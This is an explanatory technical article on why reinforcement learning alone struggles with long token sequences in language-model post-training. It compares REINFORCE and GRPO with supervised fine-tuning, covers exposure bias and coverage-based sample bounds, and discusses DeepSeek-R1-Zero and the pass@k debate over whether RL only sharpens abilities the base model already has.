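# Why reinforcement learning alone struggles to explore long token sequences, and how imitation is combined with it

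## Language models as policies, and the two ways of training them

A large language model is a program that generates text one small piece at a time. Developers first pretrain it on a very large amount of text, then adjust it in a second phase, called post-training, for tasks such as answering questions, solving math problems or writing code. Post-training mostly uses two methods. In imitation, the model learns to reproduce example outputs written by people or stronger models. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own outputs, each output gets a score, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

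Reinforcement learning struggles when outputs are long, because the model must write hundreds or thousands of tokens before it receives a score. If every attempt fails, the scores give almost no information about what would have worked. Examples supply that information directly, but a model trained only to imitate them gets no practice in continuing from its own mistakes. Most post-training pipelines therefore combine imitation with reinforcement learning, as *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (Woodward, Gao and colleagues, 2026) observes. Researchers still disagree about how best to combine them and how much doing so helps.

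### Tokens, policies and rewards

The pieces of text are tokens, which are words, parts of words, digits or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. At each step the model takes in the prompt and the tokens so far and computes a number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. The program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step.

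In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the prompt plus the tokens generated so far, and the action is the next token. The model is the policy, written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ is its adjustable parameters. A rollout is one complete output sampled from the model during training. Rollouts can be very long. *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* (2026) allows up to 28,000 tokens per rollout during training.

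An outcome reward is a single score for a finished output, often 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The program that computes it is called a verifier. Woodward and colleagues, for instance, have the model write its final formula as a short Python function. Their verifier runs the function on typically five inputs and gives a reward of 1 only if every result matches the reference answer to within one millionth. The reasoning that led to the formula does not affect the score. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the main difficulty with outcome rewards is that one final reward has to supervise many tokens. A score of 1 after 20,000 tokens does not show which of them contributed to the correct answer.

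The number puzzle Countdown, a common test bed in this research, illustrates these terms. The player combines a few given numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to reach a target. *UFT* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2025) gives the example of making 24 from 3, 5, 7 and 13. One solution is (5 × 13 + 7) ÷ 3, whose steps give 65, 72 and then 24. The paper draws the puzzle as a tree in which each node is a partial solution, each branch is a possible next step, and rewards appear only at the leaves.

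*To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) counts 1,152 paths through the puzzle when the player must use all four numbers. The first step offers six pairs of numbers and four operations, the second three pairs and four operations, and the last one pair and four operations. An ordinary program can try all these paths in an instant, but a language model has to write out its search in tokens, and there are vastly more possible token sequences than paths.

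The prompt in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) instructs the model to show its work between one pair of tags and the final equation between another. A verifier then only has to find the equation, check which numbers it contains and calculate the result. Some researchers add a small reward for following the format. In *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (2026), a correct answer gets 1, a wrong but properly formatted one gets 0.1, and anything else gets 0. This helps the model learn the layout, but it doesn't distinguish nearly correct equations from other wrong ones. The equation (5 × 13 − 7) ÷ 3, which is one sign away from the solution, gets the same 0.1 as 3 + 5 + 7 + 13.

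### Learning from demonstrations

A demonstration is an output that a person or a stronger model has written and that serves as an example. The standard way of imitating demonstrations is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Let $x$ be the prompt and $y^* = (y^*_1, \dots, y^*_T)$ the tokens of the demonstration. The model's probability for the whole demonstration is the product of its probabilities for the separate tokens, each given the ones before. The SFT loss is the negative logarithm of that product, which turns it into a sum:

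$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t})$$

Here $y^*_{<t}$ means the demonstration's tokens before position $t$. A token to which the model gives probability 0.5 adds about 0.7 to the loss, and one with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6. Training changes $\theta$ to lower the total. Each position has its own term, so a 500-token demonstration yields 500 corrections, each toward the demonstration's token at that position.

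### Learning from rewards

Reinforcement learning maximises the expected reward, the average score the policy would earn over all the outputs it might produce:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x, y)\,]$$

With a reward of 1 or 0, this is simply the probability of a correct answer. The trouble is that training a neural network requires a gradient, the direction in which to change the parameters, and a verifier returns a bare number with no gradient attached. REINFORCE, an algorithm that Williams published in 1992, gets around this. It relies on the identity $\nabla \pi = \pi \, \nabla \log \pi$, which allows the gradient of the expected reward to become an average over sampled outputs:

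$$\nabla J = \sum_y r(x,y)\, \nabla \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\,[\,r(x,y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,]$$

The reward now appears only as a multiplier on the gradient of the model's log-probability, and that gradient is easy to compute. The trainer samples some rollouts and averages the product over them.

An average over a small number of rollouts is noisy. To reduce the noise, the trainer replaces the reward $r$ with $r - b$, where $b$ is a baseline such as the average reward. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that this leaves the expected gradient unchanged if the baseline does not depend on the sampled output. The probabilities of all outputs sum to one, so the gradient of their sum is zero, and the baseline cancels out on average. The difference $r - b$, called the advantage, is how much better the rollout scored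 than the baseline. A positive advantage makes the rollout's tokens more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely.

### The two gradients at the softmax

Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, put the two methods side by side by tracing each gradient back to the logits, the numbers that go into the softmax. Write $p$ for the model's probabilities at one position, and $e_k$ for a list with 1 at token $k$ and 0 everywhere else. The gradients of the two losses (for REINFORCE, the loss is the negative expected reward) are then

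$$\text{SFT:}\quad p - e_{\text{target}} \qquad\qquad \text{REINFORCE:}\quad (r - b)\,(p - e_{\text{sampled}})$$

In SFT, the gradient at the model's output is the prediction minus the target token. REINFORCE replaces the target with the token the model sampled and multiplies the difference by reward minus baseline. Ranzato and colleagues worked with small recurrent networks that wrote headlines, translations and captions, but the result does not depend on the type of network. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) derives the same expression for the algorithms that now train reasoning models.

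Suppose the model has just written the opening bracket of a Countdown equation. It gives probability 0.6 to the token 3, 0.2 to 7, and 0.1 each to 5 and 13. The demonstration continues with 5, and the baseline for reinforcement learning is 0.25. Training moves against the gradient of the loss, so the logits move in proportion to these numbers:

| | 3 | 5 | 7 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before the update | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
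| SFT with target 5 | −0.6 | +0.9 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Model samples 5, rollout succeeds | −0.45 | +0.675 | −0.15 | −0.075 |
| Model samples 3, rollout fails | −0.1 | +0.025 | +0.05 | +0.025 |

The update after a success is the SFT update multiplied by the advantage, 0.75. Woodward and colleagues likewise conclude that, for whole outputs, successful rollouts have the same role as expert solutions in SFT. After a failure, the update lowers the sampled token and raises each other token in proportion to the probability it already had. The token 7 therefore gains twice as much as 5, although nothing in the reward favours it.

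Reinforcement learning thus imitates the model's own samples, weighted by how well they scored. It differs from SFT mainly in where the tokens come from. In this example, the model samples 5 only one time in ten, and that choice is rewarded only if the rest of the equation is also correct.

Conversely, SFT can be written as reinforcement learning. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), does this with a reward of $1/\pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)$ if a rollout matches the demonstration word for word, and 0 otherwise. The model would produce such a match with probability $\pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)$, so this probability and the reward cancel, leaving the ordinary SFT gradient. If the model would write a demonstration once in a billion attempts, the reward for matching it is a billion, and SFT makes the corresponding update without sampling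 any of those attempts.

SFT therefore also applies the same coefficient to solved and unsolved problems. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) criticises this and proposes a baseline equal to the model's current success rate. Less training is wasted than the constant coefficient suggests, because $p - e_{\text{target}}$ shrinks towards zero as the model comes to predict the demonstration. Training is still wasted when the model already solves a problem reliably in other words, because SFT keeps moving it towards the demonstration's wording.

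### Group advantages, pass@k and entropy

Many current methods build on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in its *DeepSeekMath* paper. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second model to estimate the baseline. GRPO does without one. It samples a group of $K$ rollouts for the same prompt and compares each reward with the group's average:

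$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_K)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_K)}$$

Every token in rollout $i$ then gets the same advantage $A_i$. Woodward and colleagues sample 32 rollouts per prompt. If 16 are correct, each correct rollout gets an advantage of 1 and each wrong one gets −1. If only one is correct, it gets about 5.6 and each of the others gets about −0.18. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore gives a rare success a large weight. Some variants omit this division because it also inflates the weight of prompts on which nearly every rollout succeeds. If all rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing.

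Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts sampled from a policy is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability $q$, then pass@k is $1 - (1 - q)^k$. For example, a model with a pass@1 of 1% on a puzzle has a pass@100 of about 63%. When pass@k is high but pass@1 is low, the model can produce correct answers but rarely does so on a single attempt.

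Entropy measures how spread out the next-token probabilities are. Chen and colleagues give the usual formula, in which the sum runs over the whole vocabulary:

$$H = -\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here $s$ is the prompt and the tokens generated so far. The probabilities in the table above have an entropy of about 1.09. Four equally likely tokens would give 1.39, and putting 97% on one token and 1% on each of the others would give only 0.17. At low entropy, the rollouts for a prompt are nearly alike, so a group of 32 explores little more than a single rollout.

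### On-policy and off-policy learning

Learning is on-policy when the current model sampled the outputs it is trained on, and off-policy when they come from another source. REINFORCE is on-policy. SFT is off-policy, even when an earlier version of the same model wrote the demonstrations, as the survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) points out.

In practice, reinforcement learning is often slightly off-policy. Generating rollouts takes a lot of compute, so trainers often take several update steps on one batch, and after the first step the model is no longer quite the one that sampled it. PPO and GRPO correct for this by multiplying each advantage by the ratio of the new probability to the old one. They also clip the ratio, which removes the incentive to push it beyond a set range. Woodward and colleagues use a range of 0.8 to 1.28. The correction works well while the two policies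 are close. Demonstrations from a different model can be far less probable under the current policy, which makes the same correction harder to apply to them.

Off-policy training has a weakness that Ranzato and colleagues named exposure bias. During SFT the model predicts each token from a prefix that someone else wrote, but at test time it must continue from its own prefix, which may contain mistakes. A model trained only on clean Countdown solutions has never had to continue after an error such as 5 × 13 = 55. One such error puts it in a situation unlike any in its training, where further errors are more likely. The same problem occurs in self-driving cars, where a policy that copies human drivers can drift slowly off the road.

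How much errors compound depends on the model as well as the data. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) analyze this mathematically in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*. If the model can represent the source of the demonstrations exactly, enough data brings its outputs close to that source, and the guarantee does not worsen with sequence length. If it cannot, the error can grow with length even when the model could approximate the source well. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that no training objective that sums token-by-token losses can avoid this growth in the worst case. A small model imitating a much larger one is a plausible example of a model that cannot represent its source exactly.

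### Pretraining as imitation

*Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) notes that pretraining uses the same loss as SFT. In both, the model learns to predict the next token of text that others wrote. Rohatgi and colleagues formally describe next-token prediction as a special case of behaviour cloning, the basic method of imitation learning, in which a policy learns to copy an expert's recorded actions. In pretraining, the "expert" is whoever wrote the text, and the recorded actions include worked arithmetic, proofs and computer code.

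In classical reinforcement learning, the policy starts out random and has to discover everything by trial and error. When researchers describe a language model's training as pure reinforcement learning, they usually mean that the model saw no demonstrations after pretraining. But the model already learned by imitation during pretraining, so when it attempts Countdown, it already writes digits, operators and brackets in sensible places.

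## How the search grows with length, and what pretraining changes

How much pretraining helps is easiest to see by comparison with an untrained policy that picks every token at random.

### Counting sequences

A vocabulary of $V$ tokens allows $V$ choices at each position, so there are $V^T$ sequences of length $T$. Ranzato and colleagues used this count to explain why reinforcement learning had trouble with text in 2015. Networks like theirs then had vocabularies of about 10,000 words and wrote sentences of 10 to 30 words. At ten words, there are $10^{40}$ possible sequences, and a computer that checked a billion per second would need more than $10^{23}$ years to check them all.

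A trained model concentrates its probability on far fewer words than an untrained one. Its perplexity, the exponential of its average SFT loss per token, is roughly the number of plausible next words. In the 2015 experiments, a good trained network had a perplexity of 50, against about 10,000 for an untrained one. At those values, ten positions give $50^{10}$, or about $10^{17}$, plausible sequences instead of $10^{40}$, so imitation shrinks the search by a factor of $10^{23}$ before the model receives any reward. But $10^{17}$ is still far too many to try, and the number keeps growing with length. Ranzato and colleagues never got REINFORCE to converge from a random start, and their method, MIXER, begins with imitation.

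A huge number of possible sequences does not by itself make learning impossible. Go also has an astronomical number of possible games, yet AlphaGo Zero learned it from scratch. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) attributes the difference between Go and language to the number of actions, which is exponentially larger in language than in Go or Atari video games. Reward also arrives more often in Go. When a Go program plays against itself, one side wins every game, so even random play produces wins to learn from. A random policy that attempts Countdown produces gibberish and scores 0 every time.

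Exploration therefore depends on how much of the policy's probability falls on outputs that earn a reward. There can be very many such outputs, because a model can reach (5 × 13 + 7) ÷ 3 after different preceding text.

### Small errors over many tokens

Suppose that each token has probability $p$ of keeping the output on a path that can still succeed. The chance that all $T$ tokens do so is $p^T$, which falls exponentially with length:

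| Chance per token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.00004 | about $10^{-44}$ |
| 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00005 |
| 0.9999 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |

At 1,000 tokens, a policy with $p = 0.99$ succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts. Only about one in 700 groups of 32 rollouts then contains a success, and GRPO learns nothing from the others. Cutting the error rate per token from 1% to 0.1% ($p = 0.999$) gives a very good signal, because practically every group then contains both successes and failures. An output ten times as long needs an error rate about ten times lower to keep the same chance of success.

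In real outputs, the error rate varies from token to token. Many tokens are nearly certain, such as a closing bracket, while a few determine the outcome, such as the first pair of numbers to combine. A model can also recover from some mistakes. If it writes 5 × 13 = 55 but later corrects the error, it can still succeed. Learning to check its work therefore raises $p$, even though it makes the output longer.

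Long outputs can also be rare simply because the model has a chance to stop at every step. *Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) proves that the probability of sampling an output of length $L$ is below $(1-\epsilon)^{L-1}$ for some constant $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1. The probability decays this way, for instance, when the token that ends the text has a probability of at least $\epsilon$ at every step. This limit applies to both correct and incorrect outputs. It matters less when $\epsilon$ is small, and $\epsilon$ can be tiny in the middle of a solution.

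During GRPO training of Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, output length and accuracy levelled off together. Penalising repetition and wrong answers that were too short raised scores by an average of 4.4% across several models on tasks similar to the training problems.

### A lower bound for learning from rewards alone

Liu and colleagues turn the counting argument into a theorem. They generalise the Countdown tree: every node has $B$ possible next steps and a full solution takes $H$ steps, so the tree has $B^H$ leaves. The learner picks a leaf, sees its reward, and may use everything it has seen to pick the next one. For any such learner, and any $B \geq 2$ and $H \geq 1$, there is a problem on which it must try at least

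$$\frac{B^H}{4}$$

leaves to reach a pass@1 of 50%. If $K$ leaves are correct instead of one, the bound is $B^H/4K$.

The proof hides the correct leaves at random. Write $N = B^H$ for the number of leaves. The first try succeeds with probability $K/N$. A failure rules out one leaf and reveals nothing about the others, so after $t-1$ failures the next try succeeds with probability $K/(N-t+1)$. As long as the learner has made no more than $N/4K$ tries, at least half of the leaves are still untested, and each of these probabilities is at most $2K/N$. The chance of any success within $T$ tries is then at most

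$$T \cdot \frac{2K}{N} \;\leq\; \frac{1}{2} \qquad \text{for } T \leq \frac{N}{4K}.$$

Averaged over all hiding places, the learner has found nothing at least half the time. So there must be at least one hiding place for which it has found nothing at least half the time, and the problem in the theorem uses that hiding place.

The argument depends only on the number of leaves, so it also works for trees with uneven branching. The four-number Countdown puzzle has 1,152 paths. If only one were correct and the learner had no hint about which, it would need at least 288 tries. With ten choices at each of 20 steps, it would need at least $2.5 \times 10^{19}$ tries under the same conditions.

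The theorem describes a worst case, and real problems are easier in at least two ways. First, the bound depends on the fraction of correct leaves, $K/B^H$. If the number of correct solutions grows with length, that fraction may fall slowly or not at all. Second, the theorem covers a single problem whose reward follows no pattern, but a model that has solved a thousand Countdown puzzles has learned something about the next one, such as that multiplying two large numbers overshoots a small target.

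Third, it assumes no useful prior. A pretrained model tries some leaves long before others. For any such order, some problem has its answer near the end, but people don't choose mathematics problems to defeat a particular model, and textbooks in the pretraining data contain solutions to similar ones. Liu and colleagues also show that the exponential growth disappears when the learner can start from parts of a correct solution (explained in a later section).

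### Coverage: how much the starting model already knows

A theory that includes the starting model needs a measure of how good it is. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, use coverage, which is how much probability the starting model already gives to good outputs. Call the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. In their setting, training maximises the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from it:

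$$J_\beta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta \, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from the old ones, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. Let $\pi^*_\beta$ be the policy that maximises this objective. The coverage coefficient is the largest factor by which it raises the probability of any output:

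$$C_{\text{cov}} = \sup_{x,\,y} \frac{\pi^*_\beta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The coverage coefficient is roughly the number of samples needed from the starting model to get a good output by chance, so a large coefficient means poor coverage.

A single problem with reward 1 or 0 shows why. The best policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each output by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to one. If the starting model succeeds with probability $q$, the probability of each correct output grows by the factor

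$$\frac{e^{1/\beta}}{q\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - q}$$

If $\beta = 0.05$, $e^{1/\beta}$ is about 490 million. For $q = 1/10{,}000$, the factor is almost exactly 10,000, the average number of attempts per success. For $q = 10^{-12}$, the factor is close to its upper limit of $e^{1/\beta}$, so even the best policy succeeds about once in 2,000 attempts. The penalty for moving all the probability to the correct outputs would be greater than the reward of 1.

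Foster and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of samples a learner has to draw from the model is at least of the order of

$$\min\{\, C_{\text{cov}},\; e^{R_{\max}/\beta} \,\}$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible difference in reward. The second term is the ceiling from the example. The only way around the bound is to request rewards for at least an eighth of all possible outputs, which is out of the question for text. The formal version has a somewhat smaller exponent and requires a sufficiently complicated reward. In the worst case, then, a model that almost never produces a good output needs an enormous number of samples, however clever the algorithm.

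### Why clever exploration saves rewards but not samples

The bound is on the number of samples drawn from the model, and a learner can need far fewer rewards than that. In the theory, each output is described by $d$ numbers, called features, and the difference in reward between two outputs is a weighted sum of the differences in their features. Learning the reward then means estimating $d$ weights, as in linear regression, so each scored output also gives information about unscored ones. An existing algorithm, XPO, needs a number of rewards that grows only with $d^2$, no matter how poor the coverage is.

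However, a learner that can recognize a good output still has to produce one. The proof of the lower bound uses a single hidden output with a high reward. A learner could search for weights that make the model produce it, but the number of possibilities grows exponentially with $d$. It could instead sample from the starting model until the output appears, which takes about $C_{\text{cov}}$ attempts.

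Foster and colleagues also give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that comes close to both limits. It draws many pairs of outputs from the starting model and requests rewards only for pairs whose features differ in a way that earlier pairs did not cover. The number of such pairs stays small even when the number of draws is very large. The algorithm then fits a reward model to the scores and uses it to decide which further samples to keep. It needs few rewards, but the number of samples it draws still grows with $C_{\text{cov}}$.

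Choosing which outputs to score is most useful when scoring takes a lot of work, such as when an expert has to read every proof. It helps little in Countdown and most mathematics training, because generating the rollouts takes far more compute than checking the answers with a program.

These results hold for the linear softmax policy, a simplified model that corresponds to a neural network in which training changes only the last layer. Foster and colleagues regard extending them to fully trainable networks as perhaps the most important open question.

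### Exploring one step at a time

So far the learner has treated each output as a single choice. But a model writes token by token, so anyone running it can stop it at any point and sample several continuations. This suggests a different measure of coverage, the largest factor by which the best policy raises the probability of any single next token:

$$C_{\text{cond}} = \sup_{x,\,h,\,a_{1:h}} \frac{\pi^*_\beta(a_h \mid x, a_{1:h-1})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_h \mid x, a_{1:h-1})}$$

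Here $a_h$ is the token at position $h$ and $a_{1:h-1}$ are the tokens before it. $C_{\text{cov}}$ can be exponentially larger than $C_{\text{cond}}$. For example, a solution might require 20 decisions, each between one right and one wrong option that the starting model gives equal probability. The model then gets all 20 right about once in a million attempts, so $C_{\text{cov}}$ is about a million, while $C_{\text{cond}}$ is 2.

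A learner that could judge each decision separately would need only a few samples at each of the 20 positions. Foster and colleagues give an algorithm that does something similar. It works backwards from the last position, using what it has learned about later tokens to finish outputs from earlier prefixes. It needs a number of samples that is polynomial in $C_{\text{cond}}$ and the length, but the polynomial is large. They describe the result as a proof of concept.

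It depends on the extra assumption that the best policy has the simple linear form at every token, which a reward that is linear over whole outputs does not guarantee. In effect, the features of an unfinished output must already indicate how well it is likely to turn out. This is a strong assumption for hard problems, although Foster and colleagues consider it fairly minimal. After the first line of a proof, even an expert often can't tell whether the approach will work.

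The assumption also explains why this result does not contradict the $B^H/4$ theorem. In that theorem's worst case, nothing about the early nodes of the tree indicates where the correct leaf is. Several continuations sampled from the first step would all score zero, whether that step was right or wrong. Judging single steps helps only if a feature or an occasional success further on distinguishes good unfinished solutions from bad ones.

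### DeepSeek-R1-Zero: long outputs without demonstrations

The best-known evidence against the idea that long outputs need demonstrations is the model DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, started from DeepSeek-V3 Base, a large pretrained model, and skipped supervised fine-tuning because they suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model could discover.

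The training used GRPO with two equally weighted rewards, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning and the answer between the required tags. Each step used 32 questions with 16 rollouts per question. The limit on rollout length was 32,768 tokens at first and 65,536 after step 8,200. Training ended after 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million rollouts.

On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students, the model's pass@1 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers to each question raised the score to 86.7%. The model's outputs grew steadily during training, from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it increasingly checked its work and tried alternative approaches. Training did not directly reward any of these changes. Accuracy and output length both jumped when the length limit was raised.

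The result rules out a simple version of the thesis, that reinforcement learning cannot handle long outputs without demonstrations in post-training. But it fits the coverage theory well, because the base model already solved 15.6% of these competition problems at the first attempt. If it solved a training problem at that rate, a group of 16 rollouts would contain at least one success 93% of the time. Guo and colleagues conclude that pretrained models have substantial potential for complex reasoning, and that hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough compute bring it out.

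DeepSeek-R1-Zero also had weaknesses that its rewards did not address. It mixed English and Chinese within a single piece of reasoning, its text was hard to read, and it did poorly at writing and answering general questions.

For the released model, DeepSeek-R1, Guo and colleagues therefore began with several thousand demonstrations of reasoning in a readable, conversational style. Training on them made the model better at following instructions but worse at mathematics. The first intermediate version scored 59.0% on the same AIME problems, compared with 77.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Guo and colleagues attribute the drop to the small number of demonstrations. Reinforcement learning then raised the score to 74.0%, and the finished DeepSeek-R1 reached 79.8%. The demonstrations were mainly meant to make the output readable, since the model could already find correct answers without them.

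### The same training on weaker starting models

DeepSeek-V3 Base was a very strong starting point. With weaker models, the same kind of training has sometimes achieved nothing. Liu and colleagues trained small models from 2024 on Countdown, on mathematics problems and on a logic puzzle, using GRPO with four rollouts per prompt and no demonstrations. These are some of their results, as percentages of correct answers averaged over the three training sets:

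| Starting model | Countdown before | Countdown after | All benchmarks before | All benchmarks after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3.81 | 34.08 | 17.13 | 32.15 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.00 | 8.30 | 1.55 | 3.25 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The two 3B models had the same reinforcement learning, with the same limit of 1,024 tokens per output. One improved greatly, but the Llama model did not improve at all. Liu and colleagues attribute this to pretraining, in which it had picked up fewer useful habits, such as backtracking and setting subgoals.

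The experiment does not show exactly what the Llama model lacked. The model also started at 0.00% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, which suggests that it often failed to put its answer in the required layout. This was still a failure of coverage, because the model did not produce outputs that could earn the full reward. A measured 0.00% need not mean a probability of zero, since the small Qwen model also started at 0.00% on Countdown and still found enough successes to improve. A later section covers more direct tests of pretraining's role, which run reinforcement learning on early pretraining checkpoints.

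### Does reinforcement learning extend a model's abilities?

If reinforcement learning can only reinforce what the model already samples, it may never teach the model anything new, a possibility researchers call sharpening. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) defines the term for models that train on their own judgement. Sharpening shifts a model's probability towards the outputs in which it originally had the most confidence, and so brings out knowledge it already had. The dispute about reasoning models concerns training with rewards from an external verifier, which do add information. Researchers disagree about whether this training only makes existing solutions more frequent or also produces solutions that were out of reach before.

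Yue and colleagues tested this with pass@k, allowing base models and versions of them trained by reinforcement learning up to 1,024 attempts per problem. Most were Qwen2.5 models from 2024 with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models were clearly better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts in mathematics, programming and problems with images. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the 32B base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts.

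The 7B base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19, all of them among those 23. In a sample of programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained one solved 20, including only one that the base model had not.

Lucky guesses could inflate such counts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one within 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues removed 12 AIME problems that the base model sometimes got right without any reasoning, and the pattern remained. They also read the solutions to the hardest problems that the models had solved, and found that the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 such problems in GSM8K. The programming results are harder to explain by luck, because a program has to pass a whole set of tests.

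Their own figures also contain evidence for the other side. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B with six different algorithms, three of them matched or slightly exceeded the base model's pass@256 on held-out problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level mathematics. On the easier MATH500 benchmark, all six exceeded it. The clear decline came with longer training, as these percentages for GRPO on the held-out Omni-MATH problems show:

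| | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| After 150 steps | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| After 300 steps | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| After 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Some of this decline may come from the training data. The training set had only 2,000 problems and each step used 128, so by step 450 the model had seen every problem about 29 times. DeepSeek-R1-Zero went through its data only 1.6 times. Falling entropy explains another part. When Yue and colleagues sampled more randomly from a trained model to match its base model's entropy, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. They leave open whether much larger training runs would overtake the base model. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's success does not settle this either, because its 77.9% is a pass@1 score and could in principle come from sharpening alone.

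The dispute also depends on what counts as new. If a base model solves a problem once in 100,000 attempts, its pass@256 is about 0.3%, so the problem looks impossible for it. Training that raised the success rate to 50% would count as extending the model's abilities by this measure, although the model already had a small probability of producing the solution. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would solve every problem with enough attempts, so whether a model "can" solve a problem depends on a practical limit on attempts.

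Improvements of that size are possible in principle if skills carry over from easy problems to hard ones. Suppose a model gets each step right half the time. It solves a 20-step problem about once in a million attempts, so training directly on such problems would teach it almost nothing. But it solves a three-step problem one time in eight, so a group of 16 rollouts will usually include a success. If practice on three-step problems raises its accuracy per step to 95%, it will solve the 20-step problem 36% of the time, without having seen a solution to it during training. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its base if it follows a curriculum, a planned order of training tasks.

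For ordinary training on a fixed set of problems, the evidence for sharpening is stronger, because it comes from several model families and kinds of task and agrees with the theory of coverage. It does not establish a general limit, because the models were fairly small and most of the training runs were short. In those runs, reinforcement learning had not brought out everything the base model could do. After training, pass@1 on Omni-MATH was still more than 40 percentage points below the base model's pass@256.

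Yue and colleagues call the pretrained prior a double-edged sword. It makes rewards reachable, but it also keeps the search close to what the model already tends to write, since most samples that stray far from it are nonsense and score 0. Training on demonstrations can change what the model tends to write. Yue and colleagues tested a 7B Qwen model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and its pass@k was well above the base model's at every number of attempts. The reasoning it imitated came partly from trial and error, since DeepSeek-R1 had acquired much of it through reinforcement learning.

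## Why failed attempts teach so little

On a hard problem, almost every rollout fails. People can learn from a failed attempt by working out what went wrong, but GRPO uses only the scores, so it doesn't update the model when every rollout in a group gets the same score.

### Groups in which every rollout fails

Suppose a model writes eight rollouts for one Countdown puzzle and none reaches the target. The verifier gives each rollout a reward of zero, which equals the group's average, so every advantage is zero. The gradient for this puzzle is also zero, even if the rollouts ran to 100,000 tokens. If one of the eight had succeeded, its advantage would have been about 2.6, and each failure's about −0.38.

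If each rollout succeeds independently with probability $q$, a group of $K$ rollouts contains both successes and failures with probability

$$1-(1-q)^K-q^K$$

| Success rate $q$ | 8 rollouts | 32 rollouts | 512 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 97% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 28% | 99% |
| 0.0001 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 5% |

The formula gives the same result for $q$ and $1-q$, so a puzzle that the model solves 99% of the time also produces mostly useless groups. This matters less because the model has little left to learn from that puzzle.

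Useless groups are common in practice. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) report in *POPE* that Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model, solved fewer than half of a widely used set of mathematics problems, even with 32 attempts per problem of up to 16,000 tokens each. Many training programs discard prompts whose rollouts all get the same reward. This makes each update more efficient, but the model never learns from the problems it can't yet solve.

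*Selective Expert Guidance for Effective and Diverse Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Han and colleagues, 2025) defines an output as reachable only if its probability under the policy is above some minimum. If no correct output for a problem is reachable, GRPO cannot improve the policy on that problem.

### What a penalty does to the other tokens

In a group with at least one success, the failures have negative advantages, which lower the probability of the tokens they contain. That probability shifts to other tokens, but the reward doesn't indicate which ones should receive it.

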